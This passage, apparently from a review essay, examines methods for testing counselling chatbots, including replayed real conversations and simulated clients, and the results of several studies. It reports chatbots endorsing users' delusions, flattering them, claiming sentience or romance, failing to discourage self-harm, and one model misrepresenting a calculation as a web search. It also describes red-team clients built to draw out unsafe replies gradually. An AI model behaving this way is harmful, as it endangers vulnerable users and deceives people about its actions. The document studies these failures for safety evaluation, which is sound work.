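However, as Kwan and colleagues note, a good history not only removes errors but also shows the model what a good answer looks like. This could matter a great deal in counselling. A model that reads ten replies by a skilled counsellor, each short and ending in an open question, may continue in that style. Its score would then partly reflect the counsellor's skill, and it would not have that guidance when it talks to clients.

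In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a model's earlier errors from the effect of conversation length. They had models keep a running total over many turns, looking up each number in a list, and rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when every earlier answer was correct, so length caused part of the decline.

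This supports the assumption that the error rate rises after an error, but it doesn't show whether 2% and 30% are realistic for counselling. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected, presumably because they can add up the numbers again. A counselling model has no list where it can look up why a client stopped going to choir, so reasoning may help it less.

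Tests also have to measure the two error rates separately. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested whether mistakes in a model's earlier replies stop it from solving problems it normally gets right. Success on a problem with a clean history was a fairly good guide to success after mistakes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, the latter too low to distinguish from no relationship.

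*KnowMT-Bench* (2025), which deals with factual questions, found that models answered the last question of a conversation better when given a correct history than when given their own earlier answers or no history. When models had their own answers as history, the quality of those answers correlated with the accuracy of the final one at 0.36, and by that measure accounted for about 13% of the variation in final accuracy.

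### Small average gains, large exceptions

More recent experiments show that a correct history often helps less than these results suggest. *OmniAssistBench* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that watch a video and guide the user through a task such as cooking. For the open-source models, it replaced all the earlier replies with correct ones. Scores sometimes rose, but the improvement was "not always obvious". The models quickly picked up the brief style of the correct replies but failed to use their content.

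The multi-turn tasks averaged only four to six turns, which left little time for errors to build up. Sun and colleagues also told the models in advance which route to follow, for example that the espresso comes before the milk, because a user who got different advice would do something different, and no existing video would show it. This removed one of the main ways a bad reply does damage, which is by changing what the user does next. A counselling test can't fix the route this way without telling the model what is wrong with the client.

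*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models with several system prompts. On average, giving the models a correct history instead of their own replies did not significantly improve one common measure of similarity to the reference replies. This average hid a difference between prompts. The choice of history didn't matter with the lighter prompts, but with one over-specified prompt, the models that continued from their own replies drifted away from the reference within ten turns and never recovered. Counselling products often have long, detailed prompts, so a result obtained with a short test prompt may not apply to them.

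The same experiment shows how a reference history can raise a score without improving the replies. With the reference history, all nine models scored higher on a simpler measure of shared words, but an LLM judge rated their replies slightly lower overall, though that difference could be due to chance. The models may have been copying the reference's vocabulary.

Li and colleagues found a small average gain when they replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged". To check whether the shorter history was responsible, they padded the replacement to the length of the original replies in a smaller set of conversations. The gain was 0.068 with padding and 0.069 without, so it came from removing the replies' content rather than from shortening the history.

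For someone choosing between systems, it matters more whether the wrong history changes the ranking. In *AMEMGYM*, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) examined this for assistants that must remember facts about a user over a long series of conversations. They first let each assistant talk to a simulated user, then tested it again on conversations that GPT-4.1 had held with the simulated user.

Eight language models without a separate memory system mostly kept their ranking. The biggest exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which fell from third to fifth place. GPT-4.1 rose from joint fourth to third because two other models scored lower while its score stayed the same, as expected since the conversations were its own. The model that writes the reference replies may therefore have an advantage.

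The ranking of ten memory set-ups changed more. The set-up that ranked first when tested on its own conversations ranked fourth on GPT-4.1's, and another fell from fourth to seventh. The scores were close, so choosing the wrong set-up would have lowered the score only from 0.291 to 0.275, on a scale where 1 means perfect access to the user's facts. But a developer who adjusted the settings on another system's conversations would have drawn wrong conclusions about, for instance, how many memories to retrieve. Many counselling products have memory, so they resemble these set-ups more than the plain language models.

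### The case for reference histories

Reference histories still suit some purposes. They take little work to use, because the tested model writes only one reply per item and nobody has to play the client. The test is also easy to repeat. A developer can run a new version of a model on exactly the same items as the old one, whereas a conversation with a simulated client may go differently the second time.

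A reference history works best for testing a single skill. Suppose a clinician wants to know whether a model detects a veiled reference to suicide in a client's twelfth message. With a reference history, every model receives that message in the same context. With a simulated client, an attentive model might bring up suicide by turn 3, and a less attentive one might never reach the subject. Comparing the two would show something about the conversations as a whole, but not which model recognises the hint.

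A developer can even use a reference history to measure what happens after an error, by planting one. The developer could insert the question about the other singers into the choir client's conversation, add a plausible answer from the client, and see whether the model returns to the exhaustion. Testing the same items with and without the planted mistake would give estimates of both error rates in the calculation above. This would not show how real clients react, but it would take far fewer resources than running full conversations.

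### CounselTraj reports both levels

Qi and Inaba (2026), in *CounselTraj*, tested ten Chinese counselling models in both ways. One was their own CounselTrajLM, which they trained on long counselling dialogues that a language model had expanded from short ones.

The response-level evaluation was a reference-history test in which each model wrote the counsellor's next reply at 1,278 points in 101 dialogues from professional counselling books. In the dialogue-level evaluation, a language model played 100 different clients, and each session ran until it ended naturally or reached 40 messages. The tested model continued from its own replies, and the simulated client reacted to them. The same two LLM judges scored both levels from 1 to 5.

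| Model | Response level (reference history) | Dialogue level (own history) |
|---|---|---|
| CounselTrajLM | 3.34 | 4.70 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 3.24 | 3.82 |
| Crispers | 2.73 | 3.45 |
| Psyche-R1 | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| PsyDial-Pi4 | 2.59 | 3.37 |
| MindChat | 2.34 | 1.83 |
| MeChat | 2.21 | 2.38 |
| SoulChat | 2.09 | 1.71 |
| PsyChat | 1.80 | 2.03 |
| CPsyCounX | 1.68 | 1.23 |

The two rankings are very similar. The top three and the last place are the same, no model moves by more than two places, and the rank correlation is about 0.93. A developer who only wanted to find the strongest few models could have skipped the simulated sessions.

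The gaps between models can be much wider over whole sessions than on single replies. CounselTrajLM leads SoulChat2.0 by 0.10 on single replies and by 0.88 over whole sessions. Psyche-R1 leads PsyDial-Pi4 by 0.05 on single replies but trails it by 0.93 over whole sessions. Anyone who chose Psyche-R1 based on the single-reply test would have picked a much weaker model for long conversations, at least with these simulated clients.

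The two levels also used different clients and criteria, so the source of the history is not the only possible reason for these differences. The response-level criteria covered skills such as open-ended questioning, while the dialogue-level criteria covered qualities such as the relationship with the client and progress through the session. To isolate the effect of the history, Qi and Inaba would have had to keep the clients and criteria the same.

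There is also reason for caution about CounselTrajLM's large lead. Its training dialogues average 87 messages, so it should do well in long sessions. But GPT-5.5 wrote those dialogues, and one of the two judges was the closely related GPT-5.4, and judges may favour a style that resembles their own.

CPsyCounX, which Zhang and colleagues trained and tested with their own method, came last in the 2026 study on both single replies and whole sessions. Newer competitors explain only part of this, because the original SoulChat appears in both studies. In 2024, CPsyCounX beat SoulChat on three of the four criteria and tied on safety, where every model got the same mark. In 2026, SoulChat was ahead at both levels. The judges and criteria had changed, and so had the source of the reference histories. The 2024 test used short synthetic dialogues that resembled CPsyCounX's training data, while the 2026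 test used dialogues from professional books.

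## What do tests on replayed real conversations show?

In a replay test, a model writes the next reply in a real client's earlier conversation with another system. The meaning of the score depends mostly on how the tester chose the conversations. A university team chose conversations that had gone badly for the client, Anthropic chose ones that users had sent in as feedback, and OpenAI took a random sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

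### Conversations that harmed people

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) drew on the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. These people described delusional spirals, in which a person's false beliefs and the chatbot's replies reinforce each other. The aim was to see how other models would behave in the same conversations.

The researchers cut the logs into overlapping excerpts of up to 20 messages and looked for 16 behaviours by the chatbot. Most are signs of trouble, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or declaring romantic interest. Two are protective, namely discouraging self-harm and violence. Software picked out the excerpts in which a behaviour was most frequent. A language model then rated how clearly each excerpt showed the behaviour and how well it made sense without the rest of the conversation. Eight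 members of the team read the candidates and kept up to 50 for each behaviour, which left 589 different excerpts.

An excerpt with ten client messages becomes ten test items, and the tested model answers one message in each. As in CPsyCoun, the conversation history the model sees always contains the original replies rather than its own, but here many of the original replies are harmful.

The judge, GPT-5.1, scores each reply from 0 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour. A reply counts as showing the behaviour if it reaches a cutoff of 5, 7 or 9, depending on the behaviour. On replies that people had also labelled, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human majority 79.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.51. If the human majority was right, about one in five of GPT-5.1's labels was wrong. That is accurate enough to distinguish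 a model that endorses delusions most of the time from one that rarely does, but a difference of two or three percentage points between models means little.

The differences between models were often much larger than that. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours in 15.6% of its replies and Grok 4.20 in 70.0%. The rate in the original transcripts was 86.2%. Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o showed these behaviours in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

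A model with a low rate of harmful behaviour can still be unsafe for someone in crisis. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, endorsed delusions in only 9.0% of its replies, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7%. GPT-5.4 discouraged it in 70.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 47.4%. A developer who looked only at delusions could mistakenly choose the small model for a support product.

### Why GPT-4o did better on the second attempt

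When GPT-4o was rerun on these excerpts, it scored far lower than the original replies, even though it had written about 64% of those replies.

| Behaviour | Original transcripts | GPT-4o rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (flattery and uncritical agreement) | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Relationship (such as romantic interest) | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

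Part of the explanation is that Moore and colleagues chose the excerpts because the original replies were bad. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot endorses the client's delusion in a random half of its replies in every conversation. Among excerpts with ten replies, about one in 18 will contain eight or more endorsements by chance. A researcher who keeps only those excerpts will find endorsements in about 82% of the replies. If the same chatbot then answers the same messages again, the figure will fall to about 50%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

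Those figures are close to the real ones for delusional behaviour, so selection alone could produce a gap of this size. But real conversations vary, and the researchers will also have picked some in which GPT-4o really was more likely to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour should stay high when those are rerun.

Moore and colleagues also note that the rerun had only the excerpt, while the original clients may have used a version of GPT-4o from a different date, or one with a different system prompt or memories from other conversations. If these differences made the original chatbot worse, the replay test underestimates the danger in live use. If selection explains the gap, the rerun is the fairer estimate of how GPT-4o tends to behave at those points. Rerunning GPT-4o on randomly chosen excerpts from the same logs would help separate the two explanations, because selection could not cause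 any gap that remained.

### What a longer history changes

The excerpts are short, but they come from conversations that could run to hundreds of messages, so Moore and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 with up to 400 of the messages that preceded each excerpt. In conversations where the client had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies when given no extra messages and 41.1% when given 350.

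The rise in failures is more worrying than their overall level, because some of these failures are less serious than others. The score covers the model's reply to every client message in an excerpt, including some in which the client had probably moved on to something else. Even a good counsellor wouldn't discourage self-harm in every reply.

One possible reason for the rise is imitation. A longer history contains more bad replies, and the model may simply continue in the same way. To check this, Moore and colleagues fitted the equation

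y = α + β₁(N / 100) + β₂(p / 0.1) + ε

Here y is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, N is the number of extra messages, and p is the share of earlier chatbot replies that showed the same behaviour. The coefficient β₁ gives the effect of 100 more messages when p stays the same. By this measure, delusional behaviour rose by about 4 points, relationship behaviour rose by about 6, and discouragement of harm fell by about 4. Sycophancy and facilitating harm showed no clear change.

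So the model is not just repeating one behaviour from its history. But the equation doesn't isolate the effect of length, because p counts only the behaviour in question. Three hundred messages in which the chatbot has acquired a name, a romance with the client and a shared mission could make it less likely to discourage self-harm, and p would include none of that. Adding 350 messages of untroubled conversation instead would have shown the effect of length alone.

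The two percentages also come from partly different excerpts, because the second leaves out any excerpt with fewer than 350 messages before it. Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis on a fixed set of excerpts for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. There were only 40 self-harm excerpts to begin with, from six people, so a few long and difficult conversations could account for much of the rise.

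The selection process favoured excerpts that made sense without the earlier conversation. The earlier conversation may have a larger effect when the client's messages depend on it, as they often do in counselling.

If the effect is real, trimming a long conversation history could make the model more likely to discourage self-harm, but it could also remove a client's early mention of suicide.

### Recovering from an older model's replies

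Anthropic tests its Claude models on suicide and self-harm with single messages and with longer conversations, in which another Claude model plays a client whose personality, goals and tactics Anthropic's experts have specified. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), the report that accompanied the model's release, gives results for both tests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 replied safely to 99.3% of single messages that posed a potential risk, but it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of the longer conversations. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, the figure for longer conversations was 94%.

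Part of this gap arises because one bad reply is enough to fail a whole conversation. If each reply had an independent 99.3% chance of being appropriate, 93% of ten-turn conversations would pass, and it would take about 73 turns for the pass rate to fall to 60%. The multi-turn test must therefore use harder messages or stricter criteria, or the model must get worse as a conversation goes on. There is some evidence that it does get worse, because Anthropic's reviewers noticed in other risk areas that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

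Other recent Claude models have similar scores. Opus 5 passed 69% of the multi-turn conversations and Sonnet 5 passed 63%. The margins of error are between 9 and 14 points, so the test can't rank them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

The Fable 5.1 card's section on suicide and self-harm does not include a replay test. But in December 2025, Anthropic published results for the previous generation of models from all three kinds of test, again run without a system prompt.

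| Model | Single message, clear risk | Multi-turn conversation | Replay of a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

For the replay test, Anthropic took conversations users had shared through the feedback button and selected those about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm. Older Claude models had written the replies, some of which were poor. The tested model then had to continue the conversation as if it had written those replies itself, which Anthropic compares to steering a ship that is already moving.

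The three models score almost the same on the single-message test, but their scores span 55 points on the replay test. On the single-message test alone, Opus 4.1 would seem almost as safe as its successors. Opus 4.5 did slightly better on the replay test than on the multi-turn test, so the replay test is not harder for every model. Anthropic scores the tests differently, so comparing scores between them doesn't mean much, but the order of the models within each test is meaningful.

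Anthropic updates its tests between system cards, which changes scores even for the same model, so the drop from 86% for Opus 4.5 to 69% for Opus 5 also doesn't show that Claude got worse. A better sign of a decline came in June 2026, when Anthropic reported some regressions in how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. It said changes to claude.ai's system prompt had largely dealt with them.

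Models scored much lower on the sycophancy replays. Anthropic gave them a broad set of older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, and measured how often they changed course appropriately. The rate was 10% for Opus 4.5, 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so many may have needed little correction, which would make the low rates less concerning. Still, Anthropic acknowledges significant room for improvement. It attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushing back. Users sometimes found this pushback excessive, and Anthropic had reduced it in Opus 4.5.

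The same three models did very well when Anthropic had another model play out worrying scenarios with them from the beginning, scoring 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. Evidently, a model can be unlikely to start flattering a client but still go along with flattery already in the conversation history. In the earlier invented example, the played-out scenarios correspond roughly to the 2% error rate with no earlier errors, and the replay test to the 30% rate after a first error.

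Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm but changed course in only 10% of the possibly sycophantic ones. A client who mentions suicide gives the model a clear signal to respond differently, whatever it said before. There is no such signal when a chatbot has spent ten turns agreeing that a client's sister is out to get them. Much of what can go wrong in counselling also comes without a clear signal, so developers probably can't learn much about it from a good replay score on suicide and self-harm.

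### Forecasting bad replies in ordinary traffic

These results don't measure how often clients receive a bad reply, because the testers chose difficult conversations. OpenAI's older tests have the same limitation. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an October 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.933 on a benchmark for self-harm intent, up from 0.874 for the August version, but OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

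*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for estimating this rate before a model's release. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An LLM judge checks that reply for about 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The share of replies with a given behaviour is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers apply the same judge to real traffic to see how close the forecasts were.

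The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were fairly good. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the subset of behaviours that OpenAI also tested with difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, while predictions based on the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time.

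But some errors were much larger. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been about as accurate overall, because many of the rates hardly changed. Developers most need to know about the behaviours whose rates change substantially, and the method beat that assumption on eight of those 11.

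Three of the tracked categories concern mental health. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists "mental health", "emotional reliance" and "self-harm" among the content that OpenAI disallows. The median error covers all categories, including lying about tools, so the error for these three may differ. The categories cover only replies that break OpenAI's rules, so a reply that is merely poor, such as asking the exhausted choir client about the other singers, would probably not count.

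Rare failures are a bigger problem, because OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Suppose one message in 2,000 came from a client in crisis, and the model answered 1% of those dangerously. That would be one dangerous reply in 200,000 messages, which is at the limit. A service that handled a million messages a day would send five of these replies daily, and a forecast might well miss them.

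A rate per message also doesn't show how the dangerous replies are distributed. Thirty-five dangerous replies in 100,000 could go to 35 people or to one person over a single night. A delusional spiral would be closer to the second case.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI has access to ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outside researchers could use the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their chats be published. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

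That result is useful for outsiders, and the largest errors involved tools and long tasks, which matter less for emotional support. WildChat is still a poor source of support conversations. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and people who know their chats will become public are presumably less likely to write about suicide or abuse. An auditor could use WildChat to check how a model responds when someone first mentions feeling low, but not how it behaves after a hundred messages.

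Sample size also limits what outsiders can detect. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that with 100,000 conversations, a behaviour has to occur in about three of every 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

### A conversation the new model never had

Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the share of bad replies when the tested model X continues conversations originally held by model Y. A developer about to release X wants to know r(X → X), but X has not had any live conversations yet.

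In DelusionEval and in Anthropic's replay tests, Y is an older system that had often behaved badly, so the result estimates how well X recovers from another model's mistakes. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that X might never have got into that situation by itself. It might also have got into a worse one. In OpenAI's method, Y is X's predecessor and the conversations are ordinary ones, so r(X → Y) should be close to r(X → X) if the two models lead their users into similar conversations.

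Williams and colleagues checked this once GPT-5.4 was in use by having it write replies in both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own, with everything else the same. Using GPT-5.2's conversations would have made the forecast for any behaviour wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. Most of the larger errors, including the one about the calculator, came from differences between the test set-up and the live product.

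This is some of the best evidence that a replay can stand in for a model's own history. But it applies to two closely related models and to ordinary traffic, where most users are not in distress. A counselling service that switched to another company's model could see a larger difference, because the two models may ask quite different questions.

### Do forecasts improve with more simulated turns?

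In preliminary experiments, OpenAI let the new model carry on for several turns, with a language model playing the user, to get closer to the new model's own conversations. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement in its forecasts. This seems to conflict with DelusionEval, in which 350 more messages raised the failure rate by 11 points.

However, the two experiments varied different things. Moore and colleagues varied how much of the earlier conversation the model received. OpenAI always kept the real conversation up to the chosen message and varied how many simulated turns followed it. If a user had already exchanged 350 messages with ChatGPT, OpenAI's forecast would reflect the effect of those messages even without extra turns, but a short conversation would still be short after a few simulated turns were added.

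Averages also hide what happens to a small group. Suppose ChatGPT gives a certain kind of bad reply to 10 in 100,000 ordinary messages, and one message in 10,000 comes from clients deep in conversations like those in DelusionEval. If the model fails on 30% of those clients' messages, the overall rate is about 13 in 100,000, and if it fails on 41%, the rate is about 14. OpenAI's forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5, so they are too imprecise to detect that difference, even though it would matter greatly to those clients.

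A simulated user can also add errors. If the language model playing the user is more cooperative than real people, this could cancel out what the forecast gains from including the new model's own replies.

Both findings can be true, but neither is very firm. OpenAI has published no figures for its experiments with more turns, which it describes as a possible area for future improvement. DelusionEval tested the effect of history on only one model, using conversations from a few people who had been badly affected. DelusionEval is probably the better guide for a service whose clients keep returning to the same long conversation, but regenerating one reply may be enough to estimate the overall rate of bad replies in a general-purpose assistant.

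A support service could answer the question for its own clients by applying OpenAI's method to their conversations, with their consent, and reporting long conversations separately. It would need many long conversations, because even a sample of 20,000 would have a 95% chance of including a bad reply only if such replies occurred in at least about one in 6,700 of them.

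## How well do scripted and simulated clients stand in for real ones?

A test with a simulated or scripted client lets the system build on its own replies, unlike a replay test, and doesn't expose anyone in distress to harmful replies. But the result is useful only if the stand-in brings out the failures that a real client would.

### How a simulated-client test works

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical test of this kind, developed with psychologists at the health company Sword Health. A program draws the client's age, living situation, personality and reason for seeking help, and a language model turns these into a four-paragraph life story. Claude Haiku 4.5 then plays this client and opens with "Hello." The tested model replies using its own conversation history, and the conversation stops after 20 more messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the whole conversation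 and scores it from 1 to 6 on five criteria, including clinical accuracy and the relationship with the client.

None of the 12 models tested, all from 2025, reached an average score of 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 3.83, and a small Qwen model scored lowest, at 2.16. The models did worst on communication. Their replies averaged more than ten sentences, and one psychologist objected that a model had offered four options to a client with severe depression and little energy. When Pombal and colleagues doubled the conversations to 40 messages, scores fell on every criterion. The models may have got worse as the conversations went on, but the judge also had twice as much text in which to find faults.

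To check the judge, four psychologists rated 60 conversations, in which three models each talked to the same 20 clients. The judge and a psychologist agreed on which of two models had done better with a client 66% of the time on average, while two psychologists agreed 61% of the time. The judge is therefore about as good as another psychologist, but both rates are not far above the 50% expected from guessing. An average over 50 clients is more reliable than the score of any single conversation.

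Pombal and colleagues also had GPT-5 play the clients instead of Claude Haiku 4.5. The ranking order stayed the same for 57 of the 66 pairs of models being tested. This suggests that the rankings don't depend much on which of the two models plays the clients, but it doesn't show that either one behaves like a person.

### Clients who try to cause a failure

MindEval's clients want help, while SIM-VAIL's client model is instructed to draw out unsafe replies. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a client might want, including agreement with a harmful belief, permission for a risky plan, and a chatbot to depend on. Each of the 30 resulting clients had three conversations with each of nine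 chatbots, for a total of 810.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the clients. It could not ask outright for instructions on self-harm, violence or crime, so it had to steer the chatbot towards them gradually. It ended the conversation when it judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns. Two Claude models then scored the replies, one turn by turn and the other over whole conversations, on scales from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful).

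Concern was highest with psychosis and mania and lowest with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Clients without any vulnerability got safer replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with an average score of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Because Claude models also played the client and scored the replies, Weilnhammer and colleagues retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. The score rose to 1.9, which is still low, although GPT-5 may mark more or less strictly than Claude.

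The validation is weaker than the title suggests. Twenty-seven doctors gave 488 ratings of single exchanges, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49. When two doctors rated the same exchange, their ratings correlated at only 0.41. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the team added this study after the editors asked for more human validation and a reviewer found the results unpersuasive without it. Better evidence comes from a single psychiatrist who scored 270 whole conversations and agreed fairly closely with the judge, though the psychiatrist was on the team and had helped design the test.

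SIM-VAIL has since been used to test Ash, a purpose-built system. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025, since updated), Hull, Zhang and colleagues ran all 30 clients three times against Ash without the safety guardrails that its users have. Ash scored 1.39, while the median of the nine general chatbots was 4.48. A judge from another company was about one point stricter with all the systems, giving scores of 2.47 and 5.47, so the gap stayed at about three points.

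This is a good result for Ash, especially with the guardrails off. It doesn't show that a purpose-built system is safer than the best general one, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored about as low in the original study. The nine chatbots were also no longer the newest when Hull and colleagues published the comparison. Three of the five authors work or have worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the other two have financial ties to it. The SIM-VAIL team has released its clients and code, so an outside group with access to Ash could repeat the run. Slingshot AI's audit of real Ash conversations is a separate source of evidence.

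### Does the system drift, or does the client push harder?

Across the 810 conversations, the chatbots' replies became more concerning from turn to turn. This may be because the later messages were harder to answer well, rather than because the chatbots got worse at responding as the conversations went on. A client model looking for a failure will presumably try something stronger when a mild approach doesn't work.

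One of the journal's reviewers raised the related objection that the scores alone could not show whether client and chatbot were making each other worse, because a chatbot that got worse whatever the client wrote would produce the same pattern. Weilnhammer and colleagues responded with two experiments, for which they went back to the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more.

In one experiment, researchers rewrote the client's preceding message in a calmer way and had the chatbot answer again. In the other, they replaced the bad reply with a safe one and let the conversation continue. Both changes made the chatbot's next reply safer. The safe replacement also lowered the scores of the following five replies by about 0.4 points, with no clear sign that the effect was fading. This is direct evidence from mental health conversations that a chatbot's bad reply makes its later replies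 worse.

Relative to how much conversations varied, the effect of the calmer client message was about four times the effect of the safe replacement on the next reply. The two effects aren't strictly comparable, because the calmer message came immediately before the scored reply. Still, a test score evidently depends a great deal on what the client model writes.

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of pressure on chatbots. They wrote 50 client profiles with GPT-5.2 and tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 in conversations of up to 20 turns. In one version, the client followed a prepared plan from everyday worries to difficult demands, regardless of the chatbot's replies. In the other, a planner looked for any sign that the chatbot was giving way and aimed the next message there. A conversation ended at the chatbot's first breach,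 such as acting as the client's therapist, promising confidentiality or agreeing with a harmful belief.

| Client | Conversations with a breach | Average turn of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed plan | 87.3% | 9.21 |
| Reacts to each reply | 88% | 4.64 |

The breach rates are almost the same, but breaches came in half as many turns with the reactive client. If a chatbot had the same 10% chance of a breach at every turn, it would commit one within 20 turns in 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% of conversations, and the average breach would come at about turn 7. Breaches with the fixed plan came later than that, as expected when a plan starts with small talk and applies pressure only at the end. The "slow drift" in the paper's title may therefore be due as much to the plan as to the chatbots. A ten-turn test with the same plan would probably have missed many of the breaches.

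A breach also isn't always dangerous. About half were reassurances such as "you will definitely be fine", which can harm someone with panic disorder who keeps asking for certainty, but which most people would consider far less serious than encouraging self-harm. GPT-5.2 wrote the client profiles, including the list of what counted as a breach, then played the clients and judged the replies. Cheng and colleagues checked a sample of the logs by hand, which makes gross errors less likely.

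A researcher can test whether a feature of a client causes a failure by changing only that feature. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 clients from features of 40 published cases in which a chatbot had reinforced a delusion. Each client had two versions, which moved on the same schedule from ordinary talk to mild distress, moderate distress and finally thoughts of harming themselves or others. Only one version held a delusional belief, for example that the AI was sentient.

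Llama 3.3 70B endorsed delusional content to some degree in 41% of its turns with the delusional clients, and three smaller open models did so in 53–61%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 5%. With the matched clients who had no delusions, every model stayed below 6%. Some models were also up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the delusional clients to help than the matched ones. Differences in distress can't explain these results, because distress followed the same course in both versions of each client. No one could find matched pairs like these among real clients, and simulation is most convincing in this kind of experiment.

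Like a replay of hand-picked conversations, a search for failures doesn't measure how common they are. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three small open chatbots that had given appropriate crisis resources in response to 85–92% of direct questions about suicide. Its program tried different moves for the client, such as seeking validation or showing resistance, and followed up those that led towards trouble. It found 67 distinct ways for conversations to go wrong, compared with 29 when moves were chosen at random. The chatbots were the same in both cases, so the count depends on the search method. The failures are still informative. For example, all three chatbots missed suicidal thoughts that the client disclosed indirectly over several turns.

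### What a fixed script can show

A scripted client can't adjust its pressure to a model's replies, which makes models easier to compare. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 models, as if a client had written one a day. The client begins with stress at work and a question about online privacy. By day 10 he asks whether someone is targeting people like him to alter their thoughts, and he later becomes suspicious of his coworkers and family. Four trained psychology students rated how far each reply recognised a mental health problem.

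Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised one on day 3, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did so by day 6. GPT-5.1 Instant took 7 days and GPT-5.1 Thinking took 14. Neither advised the client to step away from the chatbot, although it had become part of his delusion. Six models took at least 21 days. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro never recognised one.

Sterna and colleagues think that Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the client as ill too soon, when he might have benefited from reassurance and help with checking his beliefs. It told him to step away on 28 of the 30 days. A real client might have taken the advice or moved to a chatbot that engaged with him more, but the scripted client came back every day with the next message. Because the script didn't change, a model that explained online advertising well enough to settle a real client's worries on day 2 would get no credit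 for preventing what followed. Each model also had only one conversation, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences between models.

A script works better when it focuses on one critical moment. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested what happens when a client with suicidal thoughts turns down a referral (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*). In 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots, the client disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help up to ten times as long as the chatbot kept suggesting it, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

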